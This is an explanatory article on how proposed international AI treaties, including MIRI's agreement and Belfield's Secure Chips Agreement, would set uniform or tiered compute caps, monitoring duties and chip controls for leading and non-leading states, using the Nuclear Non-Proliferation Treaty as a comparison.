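# Uniform and tiered obligations for leading and other states in AI treaty proposals

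## Background on compute limits and the two classes of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published proposals for a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the proposals would limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Drafters have to decide whether to apply the same limits and inspections to every member state or to give leading and non-leading states different duties. The leading states are those where companies train frontier AI today, chiefly the United States and China. The non-leading states range from chip producers and middle powers to countries with almost no AI chips.

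No treaty limiting frontier AI is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes international compute proposals as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Governments have other AI initiatives, but many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety*). One of the fullest draft texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

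Drafters have no AI treaty to study, so they turn to older treaties, above all the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has divided its members into two classes since 1970. Scher and colleagues modeled the preamble of their proposed treaty on the NPT's.

### Why the proposals limit compute

A developer trains a model by passing data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, to improve its outputs. More computation tends to produce a more capable model. Researchers call this pattern scaling laws, although it is an observed regularity and not a law of nature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson et al., 2025) bases its proposal for a "pause button" on this pattern. It treats total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do, and proposes blocking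 training runs that exceed a critical amount.

AI development also depends on algorithms and data, but compute attracts treaty drafters because governments can control it most easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives the standard version of this argument. A large training run often needs thousands of specialized chips in one data center that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders have a chance of detecting it. Chips are physical objects, which makes them much easier to withhold from a buyer than data, algorithms or trained models. Compute can also be measured and reported. A small number of companies dominate key steps in chip production, including design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. The finished chips are concentrated in a few countries, so the same rule about chips can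 affect states very differently.

The first step in a treaty that limits compute is to locate the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) reason in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can rule out a dangerous secret project if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. An inventory alone is not enough, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one.

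Checking what chips are doing is the weaker half of verification. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Meters built into the chips could eventually help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to data centers at the start. A treaty signed soon would put foreign inspectors inside some of a country's most commercially and militarily sensitive buildings, so it matters a good deal which countries have to let them in.

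### The units and thresholds

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps. The companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is closely related to the MIRI text. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". This covers the initial training on large datasets as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

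Chip capacity is a rate, so it needs a different unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision (each number takes up 16 binary digits). Inspectors can use this unit to add up the capacity of chips of different makes. Both drafts require any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to go into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

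A training cap is an amount of training compute above which a treaty forbids a run. A monitoring threshold is a lower amount above which a run must be reported, approved or monitored. Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10^24 FLOP and their monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP. A developer needs approval from the treaty's authorities for a run between the two, and the authorities then monitor it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The website draft uses the same two numbers. Under its Article IV, a state must report the run and hand over the training code before the run starts. If the treaty's agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run counts as approved, unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer.

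Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they would pass the monitoring threshold in roughly a week and reach the cap in two years, though both would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their peak. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the reporting rule fairly quickly but would take far longer to break the prohibition. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Doing that in three months at half of peak speed would require around a thousand H100s, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would require about 26,000 on the same assumptions. The larger cluster and its power supply would be much harder to hide, although hiding even a thousand chips is hard.

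There is no agreement on where to set compute thresholds. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Domestic rules have mostly set higher thresholds with lighter consequences. Neither the EU's AI Act nor a 2023 US executive order prohibited any training run. The Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The order required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP until a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

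Any fixed compute threshold would also become less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would give the capability that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, so an unchanged cap would be 27 times looser in effect. The drafts therefore include procedures for changing their thresholds. Who votes on the thresholds matters nearly as much as their initial values, because a state could agree to one cap and be bound by a much lower one a few years later.

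### The NPT, article by article

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The rest of the treaty depends on Article IX.3, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five members meet that definition: China, France, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no other country could ever qualify, even if it later built nuclear weapons.

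Under Article I, those five states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and not to help or encourage a non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. The article does not limit their own arsenals. No article explicitly grants them a right to nuclear weapons, but they can keep theirs because the ban in Article II does not apply to them.

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

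**Article III** requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept its safeguards. These are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. They cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, including material outside any nuclear plant. By early 2026 only Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia still lacked an agreement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The treaty left the details of inspection to these separate agreements, much as the AI drafters expect most of their own numbers to end up in annexes. Article III also bars every member from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless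 safeguards cover the material. Export controls on AI chips play a similar part in the MIRI draft.

Article IV contains the main benefit that non-nuclear-weapon states received in return for renouncing nuclear weapons. It recognizes an "inalienable right" of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they comply with Articles I and II. Members that can do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially on the territory of non-nuclear-weapon states and with the needs of developing areas in mind. Article V also promised those states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded research and development costs.

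Article VI obliges "each of the Parties" to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. It sets no deadline and no warhead limits, and members have argued for decades over whether the five nuclear-weapon states have honored their duty to negotiate.

Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state and every member then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The five nuclear-weapon states therefore have a permanent veto, which they could use to block a change to the 1967 date, for example. Other members have a veto only while they sit on the Board. Article X lets any member withdraw on the same terms, by giving three months' notice and stating the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. In 1995 the members extended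 the treaty indefinitely, so the status of non-nuclear-weapon states has no end date.

Almost every country has joined the treaty. The James Martin Center counts 191 parties, including North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal remains legally contested. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and the first three acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Under the 1967 rule, those three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons. In May 2026 the treaty's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, and Iran was the sticking point in the final hours. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu reminded reporters afterwards that the legal obligations still stand, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate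 possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament were debating in November whether to leave the treaty.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited because the NPT contained a weapon that already existed, whereas their agreement would prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Five states had already tested the bomb by 1968, and the treaty had to include terms for them. A ban on superintelligence has no existing owners to exempt, since no state has it. Compute rules are closer to the nuclear case, because some states already have the chips, data centers and models, and a treaty has to specify what happens to them.

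### Where a treaty can be equal or unequal

Some articles of the NPT treat all members alike, though people often describe the treaty as simply unequal. A treaty can treat its members equally or unequally in four areas: the limits it sets, the monitoring of those limits, the power to make decisions, and the burdens and benefits of membership. The NPT is more equal in some of these areas than in others.

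| Part | What an AI treaty has to settle | How the NPT settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | Which training runs a state may conduct or permit | Unequal: only non-nuclear-weapon states renounce the weapons |
| Monitoring | Whose chips and data centers inspectors may examine | Unequal: only non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards |
| Decision power | Who sets thresholds, orders inspections and approves amendments | Mixed: every member votes on amendments, but five have a permanent veto |
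| Costs and benefits | Who pays, and who gets access to AI and its gains | Mostly equal in wording: all have the right to peaceful use, with some extra promises to non-nuclear-weapon states |

An AI treaty could combine these in other ways. It might set one cap for everyone but give two governments control over changes to it, or inspect only the leading states but let all members vote. Calling a whole proposal equal or unequal is therefore not very informative without specifying which part is meant.

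Within each part, drafters can choose between a uniform obligation, which is worded identically for every member, and a tiered obligation, which differs by class of state. Articles I and II of the NPT are tiered. Article VI is uniform, but its disarmament clause mainly burdens the five nuclear-weapon states because only states with nuclear weapons have any to negotiate away. A uniformly worded compute limit can affect states unequally at least as easily.

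A cap of 10^24 FLOP on every member would require companies in the United States and China to stop training new models at their current scale. A country with no large clusters would give up nothing this year, and under the 16-chip rule it would have nothing to declare to inspectors. By that measure, the uniform rule restricts the leading states most, but over a longer period it may favor them. The MIRI draft forbids new training above the cap but preserves access to existing AI, and many existing models were trained above the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow, and gpt-oss-120B, from the US company OpenAI, about five times. Anyone can download those two, so latecomers could use them too, but companies keep many of their strongest models to themselves. A country that started later could not lawfully train a model at the scale earlier developers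 had used, though it would benefit from any better algorithms developed in the meantime.

Treating states differently can also make their burdens more equal. Under the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, members would fund the treaty's agency on a scale derived from the one the United Nations uses for its own dues, with a floor and a ceiling, so rich states would pay much more than poor ones. An identical fee would burden a small, poor country far more than the United States.

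## One training limit for every member state

Three of the published drafts cap training at 10^24 FLOP for every member. A fourth has no fixed cap, only a threshold above which every developer faces audits. The MIRI agreement of November 2025 is the most detailed of the four. Under its Article IV, which makes no exception for any class of state, each party promises not to train above the cap or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so.

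Scher and colleagues chose a single limit because they think superintelligence would threaten everyone wherever it appeared, so one country outside the ban could defeat the ban's purpose. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They say little about whether a single limit is fair.

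### The limits in each draft

The MIRI agreement caps new training at 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for training above 10^22 FLOP. It also caps further training of models that existed before the agreement at 10^23 FLOP. Without this limit, a company could put another 10^24 FLOP into a model that was already far above the cap for new training.

Chips can do arithmetic in coarser or finer number formats, and a developer might try to lower its operation count by switching formats. Article II of the agreement therefore counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

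Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They set the compute cap slightly below the amount used to train strong models of August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, to leave a margin for better algorithms. They call their numbers guesses. The 2026 conference version keeps the 10^24 and 10^22 thresholds but omits the appendix with the treaty text, where the 10^23 limit appears. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats all three numbers.

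The margin has probably disappeared since. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at the cap in December 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP did in August 2025, which is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 took.

As precedents for a numerical cap, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the 1991 START treaty, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads. Both were deals between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had comparable arsenals, so equal limits constrained them to roughly the same degree. They offer little evidence about how a global compute cap would work, because it would apply one number to countries that own hundreds of thousands of AI chips and to countries that own almost none.

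The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has the same three numbers. It is more lenient about runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which may go ahead if its agency does not respond, whereas the MIRI agreement requires written approval from inspectors before training starts. Under both texts, any member could apply for exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and an exempted run may exceed 10^24 FLOP. The exemptions would mostly help countries with enough chips to use them, though.

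*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the oldest of the four, sets two thresholds. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, states must prohibit AI systems. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, anyone developing or using a system must show that they follow appropriate safeguards, which might include risk assessments and outside audits. States would review the moratorium level at least once a year, and Miotti expects both thresholds to fall as algorithms improve. The draft also bans human-level AI, regardless of how much compute it takes.

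Miotti defines FLOP in terms of 32-bit operations, but developers now train mostly in 16-bit or lower-precision formats. Read literally, the definition would leave most of a modern training run uncounted. Governments would need a conversion rule like MIRI's to tell whether the two caps of 10^24 FLOP are the same.

Scholefield and colleagues' proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) would set one compute threshold for all members but leave the number to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. A developer above the threshold could continue, subject to audits of its models, information security and risk management. The institutes would test models at intervals during development. If they found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

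Some proposals exempt an international laboratory from the limits on everyone else. Under Tolga Bilge's proposal, which Scholefield and colleagues review, only a joint laboratory could train models with more than 10^23 FLOP, and even that laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption, so their rule would also apply to an international laboratory.

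| Draft | Training cap | Limit on further training of older models | Monitoring threshold | Use of older models above the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Website draft (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |
| Compute cap treaty (Miotti) | 10^24 FLOP | No separate limit | 10^21 FLOP | Forbidden |
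| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | None | None | Left to AI safety institutes | No cap to exceed |

### How the level of the cap changes who it binds

The wording of a cap can be identical for everyone while its level determines which countries ever run into it. The time a run takes is the total FLOP divided by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that peak the developer achieves:

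time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × share of peak)

The largest cluster that could stay outside monitoring under the MIRI agreement is 16 H100s. By this calculation, such a cluster at full use would reach 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years, the times mentioned earlier. Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming, more realistically, that the developer achieves half of the peak speed but uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit.

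A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, it takes 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and eight years to reach 10^26.

The last two columns of the table give the number of chips needed to finish a run in three months, again at 40% use, and their approximate price if 16 H100s cost $500,000, as they did in 2025. The price excludes buildings, power and staff, but a developer could spend much less by renting the chips.

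| Size of run | Time on 1,000 H100s | H100s needed for a three-month run | Price of those chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours | 4 | $100,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3 days | 33 | $1 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 325 | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 3,250 | $100 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 32,500 | $1 billion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 years | 160,000 | $5 billion |

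A cap of 10^24 FLOP would constrain anyone who can spend about $10 million on chips, including mid-sized companies and modest national programs in many countries outside the United States and China. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes around $1 billion, so a cap at that level would bind the leading developers and few others. A country planning a national model of 10^25 FLOP would have to cancel it under the lower cap but could go ahead under the higher one.

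Monitoring thresholds cover smaller training runs than the limits do. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so under its agreement some academic groups would need international approval for a run of a few weeks. Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would affect nearly every country, because a single H100 at 40% use passes it in about a month. The duty also covers people who only use a system above that level, so a government with no AI industry would still have to set up rules and check that local businesses followed them.

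The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap in the three drafts. The research institute Epoch AI attributes the run to xAI's model Grok 4 and still listed it as the record in September 2026. The true record may well be higher, because many developers don't publish their compute. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. At 40% use, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in three weeks, and a training run there would pass the proposed cap in an hour.

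### The advantage of having trained earlier

The MIRI agreement lets owners keep running their current models, and its notes mention existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's summary cites an estimate of about 30 above 10^25 FLOP as of that year. Counts based on public information probably miss some models. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, the number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

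The owners of these models would keep their advantage over newcomers for as long as the agreement lasted, potentially decades. The models wouldn't wear out in that time, and although their knowledge would become outdated, the owners could update it with further training.

If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a latecomer could use that progress alone to match the Grok 4 run with 10^24 FLOP in five to six years, since the Grok 4 run used about 500 times as much compute and 3^5.7 is about 500. That wait might be tolerable, but the drafts would also restrict this progress. The MIRI agreement restricts research that would dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop general-purpose AI. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only training methods on an approved list. The website draft is stricter and restricts any improvement in the efficiency of AI development. If the restrictions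 worked, the gap would stay roughly as it was when they took effect.

The 10^23 limit on further training narrows the advantage somewhat, since owners could no longer put large amounts of compute into improving their old models. But the limit applies to each run separately, and Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. An owner could therefore apply to improve a very large model in steps, which a state without such a model could not do. The authorities could refuse the later runs, because every run above 10^22 needs approval.

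The agreement's entry into force would therefore work somewhat like the NPT's 1967 cutoff date, with two differences. No state could rush to meet the NPT's date, but governments would negotiate a compute cap in public, probably for years, and companies could use that time to finish larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, each year of negotiation would leave the largest old model five times further above the cap. The second difference favors the compute cap, which gives no government a permanent legal status and would let a company in a non-leading state keep its older models on the same terms as one in California.

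### Whether the leading states give up most

Defenders of a uniform cap can reply that it restricts the leading states most, since they have the largest programs to halt. Estimates of data center capacity support this. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could complete that many runs in a month. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, so each run would be more than ten times over the cap. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. Under the cap, nobody could use these sites for the large-scale training that helped to justify building them.

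Scher and colleagues accept that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Leading states may well see the uniform cap as unfair to them. A reader of Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which announced the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, commented that dominant players tend to resist costs they see as disproportionate. The reader cited the difficulty of getting large economies and polluters to agree to meaningful carbon limits.

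This does not fully answer the complaint about older models, though, because the two arguments rest on different comparisons. The leading states lose the most relative to their plans, but after the cap takes effect they are still ahead of every other state, and the others have promised not to catch up.

What a non-leading state loses depends on what would have happened without the treaty. A country with no large clusters and no prospect of any would probably fall further behind each year if frontier runs kept growing fivefold. The cap would stop that, so such a country might benefit quite a lot from it. States a few years behind the frontier, with money and chips on order, would be worst off. They would have to abandon training runs they could soon afford, and they have no models of their own above the cap to keep using. The "next-closest" developers, whose progress is the reason Scher and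 colleagues want global enforcement, are in this position.

The leading states would also keep their data centers, if only to run existing models. A training cap does not limit the compute used to run a model, and some models give better answers when they use more compute on a problem. With the same model, a country with 100,000 chips can serve more people than a country with 100 chips, and can use more compute on each hard question.

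### Whether open models make up the difference

Another reply is that everyone can use the older open-weight models, whose parameters companies have released for download. Scher and colleagues allow continued use partly because no government could recall every copy. A downloaded model gives a non-leading state more secure access than a subscription to a closed one, because a foreign company or government cannot switch it off.

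Such a state could also adapt the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A developer could therefore use 10^23 FLOP to train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens of new text. That is probably enough to improve the model's performance in a national language or on questions of local law.

Open models lag behind the best closed ones, however. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had reached the cyber capabilities of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ in other fields.

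Open models' lag of six or seven months behind closed ones is short at present, because a country that waits will soon get a comparable open model. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could train the next open model of that size. The lag on the day the treaty took effect would become a lasting gap between the owners of closed models and everyone else, unless those owners chose to release them, which none of the four drafts requires. Open models therefore answer part of the objection, and how much remains depends on what the leading companies have released when the treaty takes effect.

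### Ways to remove the advantage

Article II of Miotti's treaty forbids the "possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development, and its text contains no exemption for older models. Miotti's summary of the article mentions only development, so it is unclear whether the ban on possession and use was meant to cover existing models. If the ban does cover them, a company with a model like Grok 4 would have to stop using it and delete it, and no state would keep a lead from earlier training.

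People in non-leading states would also lose the services and open models they already use, including models that they had no part in training. Enforcement would be uneven, because a government can find out whether a large company has shut down a commercial service but has little chance of finding every copy of an open model on private computers. The leading states would have to give up their existing models as well as their future ones, so they would be even less likely to consent than under the MIRI agreement.

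A higher cap would reduce the leading states' advantage without taking anything away from them. At 10^24 FLOP, between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 would be out of reach for newcomers. At 10^25, about 30 models from 2025 or earlier would be, and above 5 × 10^26, no publicly known model would be. But people who support a cap mostly do so because they think models much larger than today's could be catastrophic, and some think today's are already too close. For them, a cap high enough to let every state match the leaders may be too high to serve its purpose.

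The Conditional AI Safety Treaty treats latecomers differently because it limits risk and sets no fixed cap on compute. A country could lawfully train a model as large as any in the United States if the model passed its audits. The leading developers would presumably be the first to reach a level of risk the institutes would not accept, and would then have to pause while others caught up. That is fairer to latecomers than a cap that lets the leaders keep larger models. But the institutes would have to recognize an unacceptable risk in time, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves write that nobody yet knows how to make tests for such risks valid, reliable and comprehensive.

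## Separate duties for leading and other states, and how a treaty would sort them

A treaty can divide states into classes with different obligations instead of setting one limit for every member. Some proposals give the leading states extra duties, such as assessing the risks of their models. Others put extra prohibitions on the other states, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. A few forbid large training runs in every country but exempt one jointly run project.

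Each arrangement gives governments a different reason to care which class they are in. If leading states carry extra duties, a government gains by appearing less advanced than it is. If the other states face extra prohibitions, a government gains by joining the top class early. An exemption for a joint project leads governments to compete over who hosts the project, who works there and who controls it.

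### Heavier duties on the leading states

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, recommends extra duties for leading states. The conference is an international organization based in Beijing. Chinese institutions made up most of the report's writing group, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of its two co-leads.

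The report recommends that countries share responsibility according to their development level, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Technologically leading developers would have to assess and govern the risks of frontier models, and the parties affected by those models would have a right to supervise. The recommendation responds to the complaint that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the rules. An appendix cites as precedents the UN climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and the World Trade Organization's special treatment of developing countries, which often get more time to comply.

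This principle is still far from a treaty article. It includes no compute threshold or list of leading states, and it leaves open how to classify a state when the three criteria conflict. They conflict for China in particular, which belongs with the United States by technological capacity but has a far lower income per person and is a developing country according to its government. The choice of which criterion takes priority would therefore determine China's class, and China is one of the treaty's two most important members.

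The third criterion is stranger. If a weak governance foundation reduced a country's duties, a state with large data centers and no AI regulator would owe less than a state with large data centers and a regulator, even though a dangerous training run would be more likely to go unnoticed in the state without one.

The World Internet Conference also warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk, which is normally an argument for uniform rules. Lighter duties for some states are compatible with that warning if they go only to states that could not train a dangerous model anyway. Sorting states by technological capacity would roughly achieve this, but sorting them by development level would not, because a poor country can host a rich company's chips.

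*Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025) proposes general obligations for every state, with annexes that add rules for sensitive areas such as biometric surveillance, autonomous weapons and algorithmic decisions in criminal justice. How much each state took on would depend on its capacity and technological level. The model is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country sets its own target and other members review it regularly. A new Global AI Observatory would publish annual reviews of compliance.

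A Paris-style treaty is easy to join because each country chooses its own commitments. This would be a serious weakness in a training cap, since a country that wanted to train very large models would pledge very little restraint. Carbon emissions add up across countries, so one weak pledge does limited damage, but by Scher and colleagues' reasoning a single holdout could defeat a training cap. Self-chosen commitments would do less harm if they covered reporting deadlines or the size of a national regulator.

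For general-purpose AI, though, Ullah and Sohail propose a duty that is the same in every country. Developers would have to assess risks before deployment, undergo audits afterwards and keep disclosing the effects of their systems. Most of the work would fall on companies in the leading states, because the developers are there. Effort would be distributed much as the World Internet Conference wants, and negotiators would not have to agree on which states are leading. If a company in Brazil began building such models next year, the duty would apply to it automatically. But a rule for developers does not cover what governments themselves would owe, such as money or access for inspectors, and a treaty would still need some way to tell states apart for those obligations.

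### Heavier prohibitions on everyone else

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which it describes as a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would work with an International AI Agency, modeled on the IAEA, which would develop safeguards for frontier training.

Participating states would bring their domestic rules into line with these safeguards, track their most advanced chips, and agree not to export large quantities of such chips to any state that had not shown it complied. Belfield expects the threat to work because chips go out of date within years or even months. A country could not stockpile enough to stay at the frontier, so it would need continuing access to new ones.

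The text gives all compliant members the same duties and the same right to buy chips. It distinguishes only between these states and all others, including signatories that fail to comply. The participants can reassess a country that later comes into compliance. Belfield has borrowed the export rule in Article III of the NPT but not the articles that divide members into two classes. A country that joined and passed the test could train frontier models on the same terms as the United States, so the label "NPT for AI" is somewhat misleading.

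Belfield nevertheless expects critics to complain, as they do about the NPT, that the agreement unfairly separates states allowed a dangerous capability from states denied it. Belfield gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples of large chip importers that might resent the agreement because they had no effective regulation of frontier AI.

The complaint is stronger against the agreement's likely effects than against its wording. The agreement would grow out of US export controls, and only a few suppliers need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their governments would have the most influence over the test that everyone else had to pass. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the export controls and American fears of espionage. In principle, the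 agreement would still offer China a route to advanced chips, which the 2024 export controls did not.

Later versions could also create a middle tier of states. Belfield describes chips with limited networking, which a buyer could not link into the large clusters that frontier training requires. Participating states could sell these to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips. Such a country could run AI models for its hospitals and businesses but would struggle to train a frontier model.

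Chips could also include a processor that needs a regularly renewed digital certificate, without which the chip would slow down or stop. If a country joined the treaty and then broke the rules, suppliers could punish it by disabling chips it had already bought, instead of waiting for them to become obsolete. Even if all countries used the same hardware, they would not be equally dependent, because a government that controlled the certificates would have little to fear from them.

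Belfield separately proposes a joint frontier project led by the United States, whose members would be openly unequal. The US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter program, which had three tiers of partner countries that reflected how much they paid and how much technology they received. Chip companies might eventually sell their newest chips only to this project. That would undercut the Secure Chips Agreement, because a country could meet every safeguard and still be unable to buy those chips.

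The United States briefly had a rule that sorted countries into classes. The Commerce Department published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration (Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025). The rule was unilateral, so other countries had no vote on their class. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

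The exceptions sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could import chips with few restrictions. Roughly two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect to be refused them. The remaining 120 or so, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, each had a basic limit equal to about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

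This limit was generous compared with those in the treaty drafts. A cluster of 50,000 H100s at 40% use would reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the MIRI agreement, in about 14 hours. It would reach 10^26 FLOP in two months and could match the largest known training run in ten months. The rule would have slowed a middle country that wanted to build the world's biggest clusters, but the country could still have trained models far above MIRI's cap.

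The limit also had large exceptions. According to a White House fact sheet published with the rule, an approved American or allied company could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in one middle country. An approved company based in a middle country could buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. A government could also double its national limit, to 100,000 chips, by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. This last exception let countries improve their position within their group by aligning with American policy.

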